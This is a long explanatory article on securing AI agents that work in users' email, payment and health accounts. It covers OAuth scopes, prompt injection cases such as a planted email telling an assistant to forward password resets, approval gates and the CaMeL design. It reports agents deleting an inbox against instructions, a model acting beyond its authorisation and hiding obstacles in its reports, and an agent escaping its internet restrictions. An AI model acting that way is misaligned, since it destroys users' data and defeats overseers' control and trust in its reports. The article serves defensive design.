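# Permission architecture for AI agents that act in users' email, payments and health apps

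## How agents get access to personal accounts, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as tools for searching a mailbox or sending an email. The consumer agents now on sale, including Meta's Muse, do this inside people's existing accounts. Once the user connects a mailbox, bank card or health record, the agent can read it or act in it while the user does something else. Each account or service that the user opens to the agent is a connected app. An agent's permission architecture is the set of rules and software that determines what the agent can do in each connected app, for how long, and which checks an action must pass before it takes effect.

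The possible harm depends largely on whether an agent can only read an account or also has write access, which is permission to change something or send something out. Some write actions are easy to undo, such as labeling a message, but the user cannot fully undo a sent email, a settled payment or a disclosed diagnosis.

### How a user connects an account

The crudest way to give a program access to a mailbox is to give it the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, ed., 2012), an internet standard, lists several problems with this. The program has to store the password, typically in readable form, and gets access to the whole account with no time limit. The user cannot cut off one program without changing the password, which cuts off all the others too. A break-in at any one of them exposes everything the password protects. OAuth 2.0 replaces the password with a token,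 a string of characters that represents a limited permission.

Suppose that a user, Ana, connects her Gmail account to an agent that will summarise her unread mail each morning and answer routine messages.

1. Ana presses "connect" in the agent's app, and the app sends her browser to Google with a list of scopes. A scope is a named permission, such as reading mail or sending it.
2. Google signs her in and shows a consent screen. According to Google's *How user authorization works*, she approves each scope individually. Her password goes to Google alone.
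3. Google returns a code, which the app exchanges for two credentials. The access token lets its holder use the account, within the approved scopes, until it expires. The refresh token lasts longer, and its only use is to obtain new access tokens.
4. When the agent needs to look something up, the model produces a tool call: a piece of structured text that names a tool and fills in the details, such as the words to search for. Ordinary software around the model turns this into a request to Gmail and attaches the access token.
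5. Gmail's server checks that the token is valid and covers the operation, and carries out the request. The result goes into the model's context, the text that the model has before it when it decides what to do next.
6. When the access token expires, the app presents the refresh token to Google and receives a new access token. Ana does not have to approve anything again.

That last step lets a single consent last a long time. According to a developer's tutorial, *How to Use Google OAuth 2.0 to Access Google APIs*, a Google access token lasts one hour, but the refresh token works until the user revokes it. Google lists some exceptions. Refresh tokens for apps still in testing usually expire after seven days, and once an app holds 100 refresh tokens for one account, each new one cancels the oldest. Both exceptions are unlikely to cut off an agent that a user connected months ago and has forgotten.

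What the tokens permit depends on the scopes. Google offers fourteen for Gmail, and these six matter most for an agent:

| Scope | What it permits | Google's class |
|---|---|---|
| gmail.metadata | Seeing labels and headers, without the body of any message | Restricted |
| gmail.readonly | Viewing all messages and settings | Restricted |
| gmail.send | Sending mail, without reading any | Sensitive |
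| gmail.compose | Managing drafts and sending mail | Restricted |
| gmail.modify | Reading, writing and sending, without deletion that bypasses the trash | Restricted |
| mail.google.com | All of this, and immediate permanent deletion | Restricted |

"Restricted" is the stricter class, and an app that stores restricted data on its servers has to go through a security assessment. Google therefore treats reading a whole mailbox as riskier than sending from it. The list has no scope that allows drafting without sending, so an agent that only prepares replies for Ana to review must still hold a token that can send them.

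Google advises developers to request the narrowest scope that works, and to request it only when it is needed. For example, a program that can save events to a calendar should request calendar access when the user presses the button to save an event, not when the program is installed.

### Three causes of harm

Ana's agent has the gmail.modify scope. Her landlord, Daniel, writes to ask whether she will renew the lease, and she tells the agent to answer him.

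The model may make a mistake even when nobody attacks it. For example, it might pick the wrong Daniel from the user's correspondence and send details of her finances to a colleague.

Untrusted content can also mislead the agent. This is text the agent reads that someone other than the user may have written, which includes nearly everything in a mailbox. One of Ana's unread messages contains a paragraph addressed to the assistant, claiming that she wants her password-reset emails forwarded to a certain address and then deleted. The model forwards them. This is an example of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in untrusted content as if the user had given them. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) uses much the same email as an illustration.

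In the third case, a thief breaks into the servers of the company that runs the agent and copies Ana's refresh token, along with any company credentials that Google requires to use it. The thief can now read her mail and send messages in her name directly through Gmail. Improving the model would not prevent this, because the attack does not involve the model.

Gmail's server cannot distinguish an agent's mistake, a misled agent or a thief with a stolen token from normal use, because in each case it receives a valid token and a request within the token's scope. The remedies differ. A more capable model should make fewer mistakes with names, and it may or may not be harder to mislead. Only the token's scopes, its expiry and the user's ability to revoke it limit what a thief can do.

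### Why prompt injection is hard to stop

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack in which a stranger types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. He distinguishes prompt injection, which harms the user, from jailbreaking, in which users get a model to produce something that embarrasses its maker.

Programmers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model, by contrast, receives the developer's instructions, Ana's request and the stranger's email as one continuous text, and it has no dependable way to rank a sentence by its source. Researchers have tried to add a distinction between instructions and data by training models to prioritize genuine instructions, marking passages as data, or running filters that look for attacks.

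Defences against prompt injection have so far done poorly in tests. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, summarised an October 2025 paper in which fourteen researchers, some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Earlier tests had mostly used fixed lists of attacks. When these researchers let the attacker revise each attempt based on the last one, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time, although most had originally been reported to have failure rates near zero. The best of the twelve, a filter named PIGuard, had stopped every attack on a fixed list but failed against 71% of the adaptive attacks. Human attackers, 500 people competing for a $20,000 prize fund, got past every defence. The defences date from 2025 and the attackers were persistent, so the figures do not give the odds that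 any one spam email will succeed. But anyone who wants to attack users of a commercial agent can buy the same agent and practise on it.

Willison has also collected dozens of successful attacks on commercial products since 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. The vendors fixed almost all of these vulnerabilities quickly, usually by blocking the route by which the data left. These fixes tightened the permissions around the model but did not correct the weakness in the model itself.

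Security engineers knew about this kind of fault long before language models. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority for that person's purposes. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write to the directory where it kept statistics. Users could also name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

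Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The compiler had authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and could not specify which one it was using for each file. His remedy was the capability, a single reference that both identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no rights to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

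Ana's agent is in the compiler's position because it holds her authority and takes text from strangers. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), made this comparison and described the language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". Tymshare could change its compiler to name the authority behind each write, but The Record reported that the traditional repairs do not carry over to language models. The software around the model, however, is ordinary code and can keep track of who asked for what.

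### What is at stake in email, payments and health

Email is the most exposed of the three kinds of app, because anyone who knows the address can send text for the agent to read. The mailbox also receives password resets for the user's other accounts, so an intruder who can read Ana's mail can often take over a bank or shop account that she never connected to the agent.

The recipient of a payment may not intend to return the money. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?* (October 2026), the lawyer Douglas Wood argued that a user who gives an agent a card makes it an authorised user. If the agent overspends, the card issuer will argue that the user authorised the spending, and in Wood's view American federal law does not protect the user from the loss. This is one lawyer's reading, but it suggests that users should not count on getting their money back.

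An agent with read-only access to a medical record can still cause harm by including a diagnosis in an email or a web search. Once an employer learns of the diagnosis, the disclosure can't be undone, whereas a bank can replace a card and sometimes reverse a payment.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is three properties that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content (which can carry the attacker's instructions), and the ability to communicate externally (which lets the agent send the data out). The theft requires all three. Loading an image or opening a web page counts as external communication, because the requested address can contain the stolen text. An agent with read-only access to a mailbox and no tool for sending email can still leak messages this way.

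Theft of data is only part of the danger, as Willison acknowledged, since an injected instruction can also delete files or spend money. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers those cases as well. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta proposed, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within one session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
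- C: it can change state (delete, pay, book) or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three within a single context should not run without human approval or some other reliable check.

Meta's example is an email assistant, and the same reasoning applies to Ana's. Without A, the agent processes mail only from senders she trusts, so the stranger's instruction never reaches the model. Without B, the instruction arrives, but the agent can access only a test mailbox with nothing worth stealing. Without C, the instruction arrives and the agent can read the private mail, but it can write only to trusted recipients, or only after Ana has checked the draft. Any two properties are tolerable because the attack can't be completed without the third.

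Meta first labelled each pair in its diagram "safe", and Willison objected that an agent with A and C can do harm without seeing any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can act only where it can't reach anything important, such as in a sealed test environment. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply answers the objection, but it leaves designers of personal agents few options, because a real mailbox, bank account or health record always counts as B. They can only keep strangers' text away from the agent or supervise what it does, and an email agent that ignores strangers is much less useful. Even a list of trusted senders is an imperfect filter, since friends forward newsletters and sometimes have their accounts hijacked.

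Meta acknowledges that the rule does not address an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, or prevent milder effects of prompt injection, such as a false statement in a summary. It also acknowledges that the rule fails when the user confirms a warning without reading it. An agent that follows the rule could still send Ana's letter to the wrong Daniel, and a thief with her refresh token could access her account without using the agent.

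### Four principles

In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, David C of the NCSC advises designers to reduce the likelihood and impact of prompt injection instead of hoping for a cure. David C also warns that a language model may be unsuitable for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. Four principles apply this advice to personal accounts and extend it to errors and stolen credentials.

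- Read-only planning means that the agent works out what to do with no power to change anything until the user or a program has checked the plan, which guards against prompt injection and catches some of the model's errors.
- A gate is a check in ordinary software, outside the model, that every irreversible action must pass before it takes effect, so that neither an error nor an injected instruction is enough to send the email or make the payment.
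- Least privilege with expiring tokens gives the agent only the permissions that its present task needs, and only while the task lasts, which limits what a thief can do with a stolen credential and how far an error or an injection can spread.
- Context isolation keeps data from different apps in separate contexts, with only declared items passing between them, so that an injected instruction in an email never meets the user's health record.

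Under the principle of least privilege, which Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder described in 1975, every program and user should work with the fewest privileges the job requires, mainly to limit the damage from an accident or error. The Gmail scopes meet that standard only roughly, because a token that lets the agent reply to one landlord also lets it write to anyone else.

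## The OpenClaw inbox deletion: why an instruction to ask first is not a gate

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, let an AI agent look through her email. She told it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval, but it deleted hundreds of messages without asking. Many users would think her instruction was a sufficient precaution.

### What happened

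The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that Yue ran on a Mac mini. For some weeks she had used it on what she called a "toy inbox", where it only suggested messages to archive or delete. She then gave it the same kind of task on her real inbox, adding "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*. The agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue messaged it from her phone to stop, but it kept deleting until she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes.

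Gizmodo reported that Yue lost her entire inbox. Windows Central and the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, put the loss at hundreds of emails. These accounts and the one in Fortune (2026) all rest on Yue's posts on X, and none independently confirms what happened or why.

Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the compression of an agent's context, and that her instruction was lost in the process. Another user suggested that the agent might have had standing instructions to be proactive. Yue replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find beforehand but might have missed something, and that she had not worked that part out. The cause is uncertain, but on either explanation her instruction failed because it existed only as text for the model to read.

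### How an instruction gets lost

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. Each email the agent reads is added to the context alongside the user's instruction. When the context is nearly full, the software around the model replaces the older text with a shorter summary, usually written by the model. Suppose the summary records that the user wants a tidier inbox and that the agent has found 400 messages to delete, but omits the instruction to ask first. The model then has a list of messages to delete and nothing in its context telling it to wait for approval. A small test mailbox might never fill the context, so weeks of success there would not reveal the problem.

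An instruction to ask first can fail even if it survives compaction. The model may give more weight to another instruction, such as a standing request to be proactive or text a stranger has planted in an email. It may also misread the user. If Ana replies "good list" to a set of suggestions, the model might take that as permission to delete everything on it.

After the deletions, OpenClaw sent Yue an apology and reported that it had saved a rule to its memory requiring it to show the plan and get explicit approval before acting. If the software reloads that rule into every new context, compaction will no longer remove it, but the model can still misread it or give it too little weight.

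Yue had asked only for suggestions, which required only read access. If her mail was on Gmail, a token with the gmail.readonly scope would have been enough, and Google's server would have refused every deletion, whether or not her instruction was still in the model's context.

### Rules in the prompt and rules at the tool

In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (August 2026), Millstone, Akidau and colleagues measured how much it matters where a rule is enforced. They built a proxy, a program that relays requests between an agent and the services it uses. The experiment used mock versions of Jira, which software teams use to track work, and ServiceNow, which companies use for IT requests.

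The proxy keeps the credential for each service, so the agent never holds it. The platform attaches the agent's identity to every call, outside the text the agent writes, so the agent cannot choose which rules apply to it. The proxy then identifies the requested operation, the records involved and the details of the request, and checks these against two sets of rules. The owner of the data writes the first set, which limits what any agent may do. The second set applies to one particular agent and can only narrow that limit.

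The proxy denies every call by default. If one of the owner's rules makes a call eligible, the most restrictive matching rule determines whether the proxy permits, denies or defers it. The proxy holds a deferred call back from the service and denies it if nobody approves it in time. It can also reduce the number of records a permitted call requests, or remove sensitive fields from the reply before the model sees them. Millstone and colleagues prove, under stated conditions, that the order of the rules does not affect the result and that the second set of rules can never permit anything the owner's rules alone would not.

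They ran 71 tasks on four models: Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Some agents had no rules for handling data, some had six rules in the prompt, and some had the same six rules plus the proxy. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether the agent had completed each task.

| Outcome | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt, plus proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data entered the model's context | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
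| An exact protected value appeared in the answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| A forbidden change took effect | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| Any of these failures | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| The agent did the requested task | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| The agent finished allowed work without a breach | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The written rules prevented only about a third of forbidden changes, the failures closest to Yue's case. They were much better at keeping data out of the final answer, but by then the model had already seen it. Millstone and colleagues found that adding the proxy reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 27.7 to 54.9) when each family of related tasks had equal weight. In a further test on 20 of the tasks, an AI attacker that revised its requests after each reply caused a failure in 173 of 231 runs with prompt rules alone and in 2 of 227 with the proxy.

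The proxy also stopped agents from completing some tasks. Agents using it completed none of the 12 tasks, out of 71, that asked for something the policy denied or deferred. Where the proxy only trimmed the request or the reply, agents completed the task 71.7% of the time. The researchers chose tasks to which the policy would often apply, so the drop in completed tasks does not measure how often a proxy would interfere with ordinary use.

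The authors work for Redpanda Data, which has a production version of the system, and they tested only with mock services. The proxy also did not prevent inference, and in four trials an agent worked out a hidden email address from a person's name and the organisation's usual address format. The largest gap for inbox agents is in approvals. Only two tasks led to a deferred call, and the released prototype cannot resume a call once someone approves it. The results are good evidence that a tool boundary can refuse forbidden actions, but the experiments did not test whether it can reliably ask a person and then proceed.

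### A delete function that requires approval

An "ask before deleting" instruction in the prompt does not prevent a user's agent from deleting 40 messages without asking, because the delete function still runs whenever the model calls it. A gated delete function runs only with an approval that the model cannot produce.

1. The model calls the delete function with a list of the messages. The gate stores the exact request and computes a digest, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the request changes.
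2. A separate program shows Ana the senders and subject lines on her phone. It takes them from the mailbox, using the stored list, and ignores the model's description of what it is about to do.
3. If Ana approves, her phone signs the digest with a private key that the agent cannot read.
4. The gate verifies the signature, confirms that the approval has not expired and that nobody has used it before, and deletes those 40 messages.

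If compaction erases Ana's instruction halfway through, the function still won't run without her signature. The model can't produce that signature, even if it writes that Ana has approved.

Millstone and colleagues set similar conditions for resuming a deferred call. The approval must arrive through a channel the agent can neither read nor forge, it must apply to a complete and unchangeable copy of the call, and it must work only once. They say Redpanda's production system ties each approval to the request's digest, the person who gave it and the policy version, but their evaluation does not cover that system.

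The gate must also be the only route to the mailbox. An agent that can run commands on its owner's computer might find a mail password stored there and use it to bypass the delete function. Removing that function from the model's list of tools does not help if the agent can still call it. The gate should therefore hold the credential, preferably on a machine or account that the agent cannot control. Meta's Muse, a commercial product, has a separate program that checks every outgoing action.

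### Which actions need a gate

If Ana had to approve every label, she would soon approve requests without reading them. OpenAI's advice to developers separates actions by whether the user can undo them. According to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, the suggested prompts have the model make reasonable, reversible assumptions and keep working, but check in before irreversible or destructive actions. This is a sensible place to draw the line, but the prompt leaves it to the model to apply it. Software can enforce a similar line if the designer sorts the actions in advance, using three questions:

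- Reversibility: can the user restore the earlier state without anyone else's cooperation, and is she likely to notice the problem in time?
- Reach: how many messages, accounts or other people does the action affect?
- Cost: what is the worst loss that one mistake could plausibly cause?

The answers depend on the details of the call as well as the function. Deleting one newsletter and deleting 400 messages use the same function but should be treated differently. An action can run without a check if it is reversible, affects few items and would do little harm if wrong. If it is reversible but affects many items, the software should limit how many the agent can change. Every irreversible action goes through the gate. A rule the user set earlier is enough when a mistake would do little harm, but she has to approve the particular action when the harm could be serious.

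| Action | Can the user undo it? | Reach and cost | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Email:** label a message | Yes | One message, little cost | Run and log |
| Move messages to the trash | Yes, until the service empties it | Grows with the number | Run up to a limit, then ask |
| Reply within an existing thread | No | The people in the thread | Gate checks recipients and attachments |
| Write to a new recipient | No | Could expose private information | User approves recipient and text |
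| Forward all future mail | The rule, but not mail already sent | Includes password resets | Withhold the permission |
| **Payments:** prepare a payment | Yes | None until someone submits it | Run |
| Pay a regular bill | Not alone | Known payee and usual amount | Gate checks both against the user's limits |
| Pay a new payee | Not alone | Could be a large loss | User approves payee and amount |
| **Health:** book an appointment | Usually, by cancelling | Possibly a fee | Run if free to cancel, otherwise ask |
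| Send a record to someone | No | The recipient can copy it | User approves recipient and document |
| Search the web for a named diagnosis | No | Tells an outside company | Remove identifying details or ask |

Some entries depend on the user. Ana might let the agent reply to her friends without asking, while a lawyer might want to approve every message to a client.

An agent can sometimes keep working while it waits for an answer. OpenAI's guide describes a tool that lets GPT-6.2 ask the user a question and continue any work that does not depend on the answer. With this tool and a gate, Ana's agent could sort the rest of her mail while the 40 deletions wait.

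### Undo, delay and stop

Designers can reduce the number of approvals by making more actions reversible. The simplest way is to have the agent write drafts and let the user send them. Since a Gmail token that allows drafting also allows sending, the software that holds the token must block sending.

For deletions, the function can move messages to the trash and give the agent no way to empty it. This protects Ana only if she notices the loss before the service empties the trash, so the software should send her a regular list of what the agent has removed.

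Delayed sending does something similar for outgoing mail. The gate might hold each message for ten minutes so that Ana can cancel it. This helps little if the agent writes the message while she is asleep, so the gate could hold overnight mail until morning.

A batch limit should count actions over time. If it applies only to each call, the agent can delete 400 messages by making 40 calls that delete ten each. With a limit of 20 deletions an hour, Yue would probably have lost only a few messages before she reached the computer. To enforce such a limit, the gate needs a record of past actions that the agent cannot alter.

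Yue first tried to stop OpenClaw by messaging the agent itself. Such a message only adds text to the model's context. The model may not read it until it has finished a series of tool calls, or may read it and continue anyway, and it is unclear from her account which happened. A stop control should act on the gate instead. Pressing a button on Ana's phone would make the gate refuse all further calls and cancel any email still waiting to go out. Revoking the agent's access at the mail service is a useful backup, although on some services an access token may keep working until it expires. Killing the processes worked for Yue because the agent ran on her own machine, but users cannot do that when a company runs the agent on its servers.

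### Will better training make gates unnecessary?

A better-trained model might have waited, as Yue asked. The best evidence for relying on training is an OpenAI test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it is authorised to do. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards used in production, and its successor GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also found the newer model significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions or lose data in realistic browsing and office tasks. These are the developer's own tests, but they suggest a substantial improvement.

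Britain's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes acted outside its scope in simulations even after being told the limits, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The simulations did not include OpenAI's standard safeguards.

The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, did worse than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's own tests, and in late September 2026 OpenAI withheld it from a planned October release. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reported that the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and at times used outside tools even when that might be unsafe. It was also not always honest about which actions it had taken. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short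 on "staying within scope and authorization". Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", or giving up when a task runs into obstacles. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. The persistence that makes an agent useful can evidently also make it less likely to stop and ask.

OpenAI's tests caught the problem before release, which counts in favour of careful training and testing. GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes passages from its system card, the developer's report on the model's tests and risks. According to those passages, the model was similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. An agent's own report is therefore a poor basis for approving or reviewing its actions, so the gate should show the user the actual request and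 keep its own log.

A model that makes no errors in 300 independent trials could still have a true error rate as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. Even at one error in 1,000, an agent that takes 20 irreversible actions a day would get about seven of them wrong each year. Better training would reduce that number, and it justifies letting agents take more reversible actions without asking. But a gate's rules stay the same when a developer replaces the model behind an agent. That can happen at any time, and the new model may behave worse, as GPT-6.1 Astra did.

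OpenAI does not rely on training alone either. It says that preparing GPT-6 Astra for release required stronger protections against unauthorised actions. After an agent got past its internet restrictions in September, the company paused training of its most capable models. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that the company resumed training only after cutting off the models' internet access. Giving an inbox agent a read-only token is the same kind of remedy.

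## CaMeL: fixing the plan before the agent reads untrusted content

A gate at the mailbox can check an email's recipient, but it has no record of how the agent got the address. When Ana's agent sends a file, the request looks the same whether she typed the address herself or a stranger planted it in her meeting notes. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), keeps that record and makes the agent commit to a plan before it reads anything a stranger could have written.

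CaMeL is a strict form of read-only planning. Its planner receives only the user's request and a description of the tools, and none of her data, whereas OpenAI's dots can use read-only tools while they plan.

### The dual-model pattern

*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) traces the design to the dual-model pattern, which Willison proposed in April 2023. The pattern divides an agent between two language models. The privileged model takes the user's request and can call tools, but never sees the content of an email or file. The quarantined model reads that content and has no tools.

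When the quarantined model summarises an email, ordinary software stores the summary under a label such as $email-summary-1. The privileged model can have the software show $email-summary-1 to the user without reading the summary itself. An instruction hidden in the email therefore reaches only the quarantined model, which cannot carry it out.

The CaMeL paper identifies a gap in this pattern, which is that the quarantined model still supplies values that end up in tool calls. If the privileged model asks it for Bob's email address, someone who has tampered with the text can choose the address it returns, and the software will send Bob's document to that address.

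### How CaMeL carries out a request

Suppose Ana writes, "Send Bob the document he asked for in our last meeting," and adds that the document's name and Bob's address are in the meeting notes. CaMeL's developers use nearly the same request as their example. From these words alone, the privileged model writes a short program. In simplified form:

```
notes    = find_latest_meeting_notes()
doc_name = extract("document Bob asked for", notes)
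address  = extract("Bob's email address", notes)
document = fetch_file(doc_name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

The program goes to an interpreter, a piece of ordinary software that runs it line by line and makes the tool calls itself.

1. The interpreter fetches the notes and stores them. The privileged model does not see them.
2. For each "extract" line, the interpreter gives the notes to the quarantined model with one narrow question and a required format. The answer to the second question, for example, must have the form of an email address.
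3. The interpreter tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. A value derived from another inherits its tags, so "address" carries a tag showing that it came from the notes.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that receives the call, its arguments and their tags. The policy returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. Ana's policy for sending email might allow any recipient whom she named in her request or who is in her contacts, and require her approval for anyone else.

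CaMeL is short for "capabilities for machine learning", and the capabilities are these tags. Unlike Hardy's capability, which granted access to one particular file, a CaMeL tag only describes a piece of data, and the policy determines what the tag permits.

Computer scientists call this kind of tracking information-flow control and have worked on it since the 1970s. It works only if the interpreter can follow every value through the program, so CaMeL accepts only a restricted version of Python. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the restrictions rule out features such as open-ended loops. CaMeL's developers chose Python because language models already write it well.

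Splitting the work between two models can also improve privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so a small model on Ana's device could read her files. The company that runs the larger planning model would then receive her request but not the files.

### A tampered meeting note

Several people can edit the notes from Ana's meeting, and one of them changes them before she makes her request. The outcome depends on what that person wrote.

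If the altered notes contain an instruction to forward Ana's password-reset emails to a stranger, the attack fails because the privileged model wrote the program before anyone opened the notes, and the program has no line that forwards mail. The instruction may well mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only return a wrong document name or address. The program alone determines which tools run and in what order, a property security engineers call control-flow integrity.

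The altered notes might instead contain a false address for Bob and no instructions at all. Fixing the plan doesn't prevent this attack, because the program still runs exactly as the privileged model wrote it. Every step is one that Ana wanted, but the document goes to a thief. In CaMeL, the tag on "address" shows that it came from a file other people can edit. The address is also not in Ana's contacts, so the policy withholds the email until she has looked at it.

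Bob might have tampered with the notes himself. He leaves his own address alone and writes that he asked for the salary review. A policy that checks only the recipient would let this through, since Bob is in Ana's contacts. To stop it, the policy must also check the tag that lists who may read the document, and refuse if Bob is not included.

| What the altered notes contain | Effect on the plan | Fixed plan alone | Fixed plan and tracked data |
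|---|---|---|---|
| An instruction to forward password resets | None | Stops the attack | Stops the attack |
| A false address for Bob | None, but the recipient is wrong | The thief gets the document | Ana has to approve the address |
| The name of a confidential file | None, but the attachment is wrong | Bob gets the file | Stops the attack if the policy checks who may read the file |

The tracking does not show whether an address is correct. If Bob's real address is new to Ana, she gets the same approval request as she would for a false one, and has to work out for herself which it is.

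### Plan-then-execute

Some agents don't need a system as complex as CaMeL. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), including three of CaMeL's developers, describe six designs. In each, untrusted content that the agent has taken in must have no way to trigger a consequential action. The researchers think general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable security guarantees, so each design gives up some flexibility.

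In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent lists its tool calls before it reads any outside data. The results can fill in details later, but they cannot add or replace calls. For example, if a user asks the agent to send today's schedule to "my boss John Doe", the agent plans to read the calendar and then email john.doe@company.com. A malicious calendar entry cannot add a third step or change the recipient, but it can alter the text of the email.

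Plan-then-execute protects John Doe's address because it is in the plan from the start. But the agent has to look up Bob's address in the notes, so anyone who controls the notes can change it. Plan-then-execute is enough for a personal agent when the user's request supplies the details that matter, such as the payee and the amount. When the agent has to find one of these details in something it reads, the designer needs either CaMeL's tracking or a gate where the user checks that detail.

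The same paper describes CaMeL as "code-then-execute", a generalisation of plan-then-execute in which the plan is a full program. Even in this version, untrusted content can change the body of an email. CaMeL's tags can stop private text from reaching the wrong reader, but if a calendar entry is false, the schedule emailed to John Doe will be false too.

### Results on AgentDojo

CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a widely used benchmark for prompt injection. It simulates four environments: the messaging service Slack, a travel agency, a bank, and a workplace with email, calendar and files. They include 74 tools, 97 tasks, such as paying a bill or reserving a hotel, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. Pairing every task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 attack cases, and a later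 version has 949.

Ordinary code grades the results. For most actions, it compares the mailbox or bank account before and after the run. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge because an injected instruction that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, compared CaMeL with other defences, including a filter of their own that removes suspicious text from each tool's output before the agent reads it. These are the figures for agents running on GPT-4o, a 2024 model:

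| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0.0% |
| Filter on tool outputs | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |

CaMeL's row needs some caution because Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce its results. They reported the published figures alongside their own measurements of the undefended agent and the filter. The 53.6% has a margin of about ten percentage points either way, but the loss of usefulness without an attack still looks large. Under attack, that loss disappears because injected text also keeps the undefended agent from finishing its work.

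CaMeL costs more to run as well. Its developers reported that it needs 2.82 times the input tokens and 2.73 times the output tokens of an agent without it. (These tokens are the short pieces of text by which companies bill the use of a model, and have nothing to do with access tokens.)

Some tasks fail because the privileged model must write code to parse a tool's output before it has seen any. An ordinary agent can find the date in a search result by reading it. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents that communicate, found that CaMeL performed reasonably only after the researchers added a full description of each tool's output format. The original CaMeL tests also needed these descriptions. Someone has to write each description only once, but an agent that connects to hundreds of consumer apps would need descriptions for all of them.

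The zero in the last column is weaker evidence than it seems. A simple filter also scored zero, and Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that AgentDojo's attacks are too weak to separate good defences from mediocre ones. PIGuard also had a perfect score, but lost it once attackers could adapt to it.

The better argument for CaMeL is its structure. A filter works only if a model recognises the attack, and the attacker can keep rewording it. In CaMeL, no wording in the notes can add a line to the program, because the model that writes the program never reads the notes. This argument covers attacks that try to change the plan, but protection against the false address depends on how good CaMeL's policy is.

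### Tasks whose steps depend on what the agent reads

A program written in advance can still respond to what the agent finds, because it can contain branches. Ana might say, "If Daniel offers the old rent, accept. Otherwise ask him for a call." The privileged model writes both replies into the program, and the quarantined model only has to answer yes or no to whether Daniel offered the old rent. But if Ana says, "Do whatever the letting agency asks in its email," the privileged model can't write the steps in advance, because they are in the email.

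Beurer-Kellner and colleagues reply that an email and calendar assistant should very seldom need untrusted data to determine which actions it takes or in what order, provided that its plans can handle, say, an unknown number of recipients. This is persuasive for single requests, but less so for a standing instruction such as Ana's, to answer routine messages each morning, because the incoming mail determines what there is to do.

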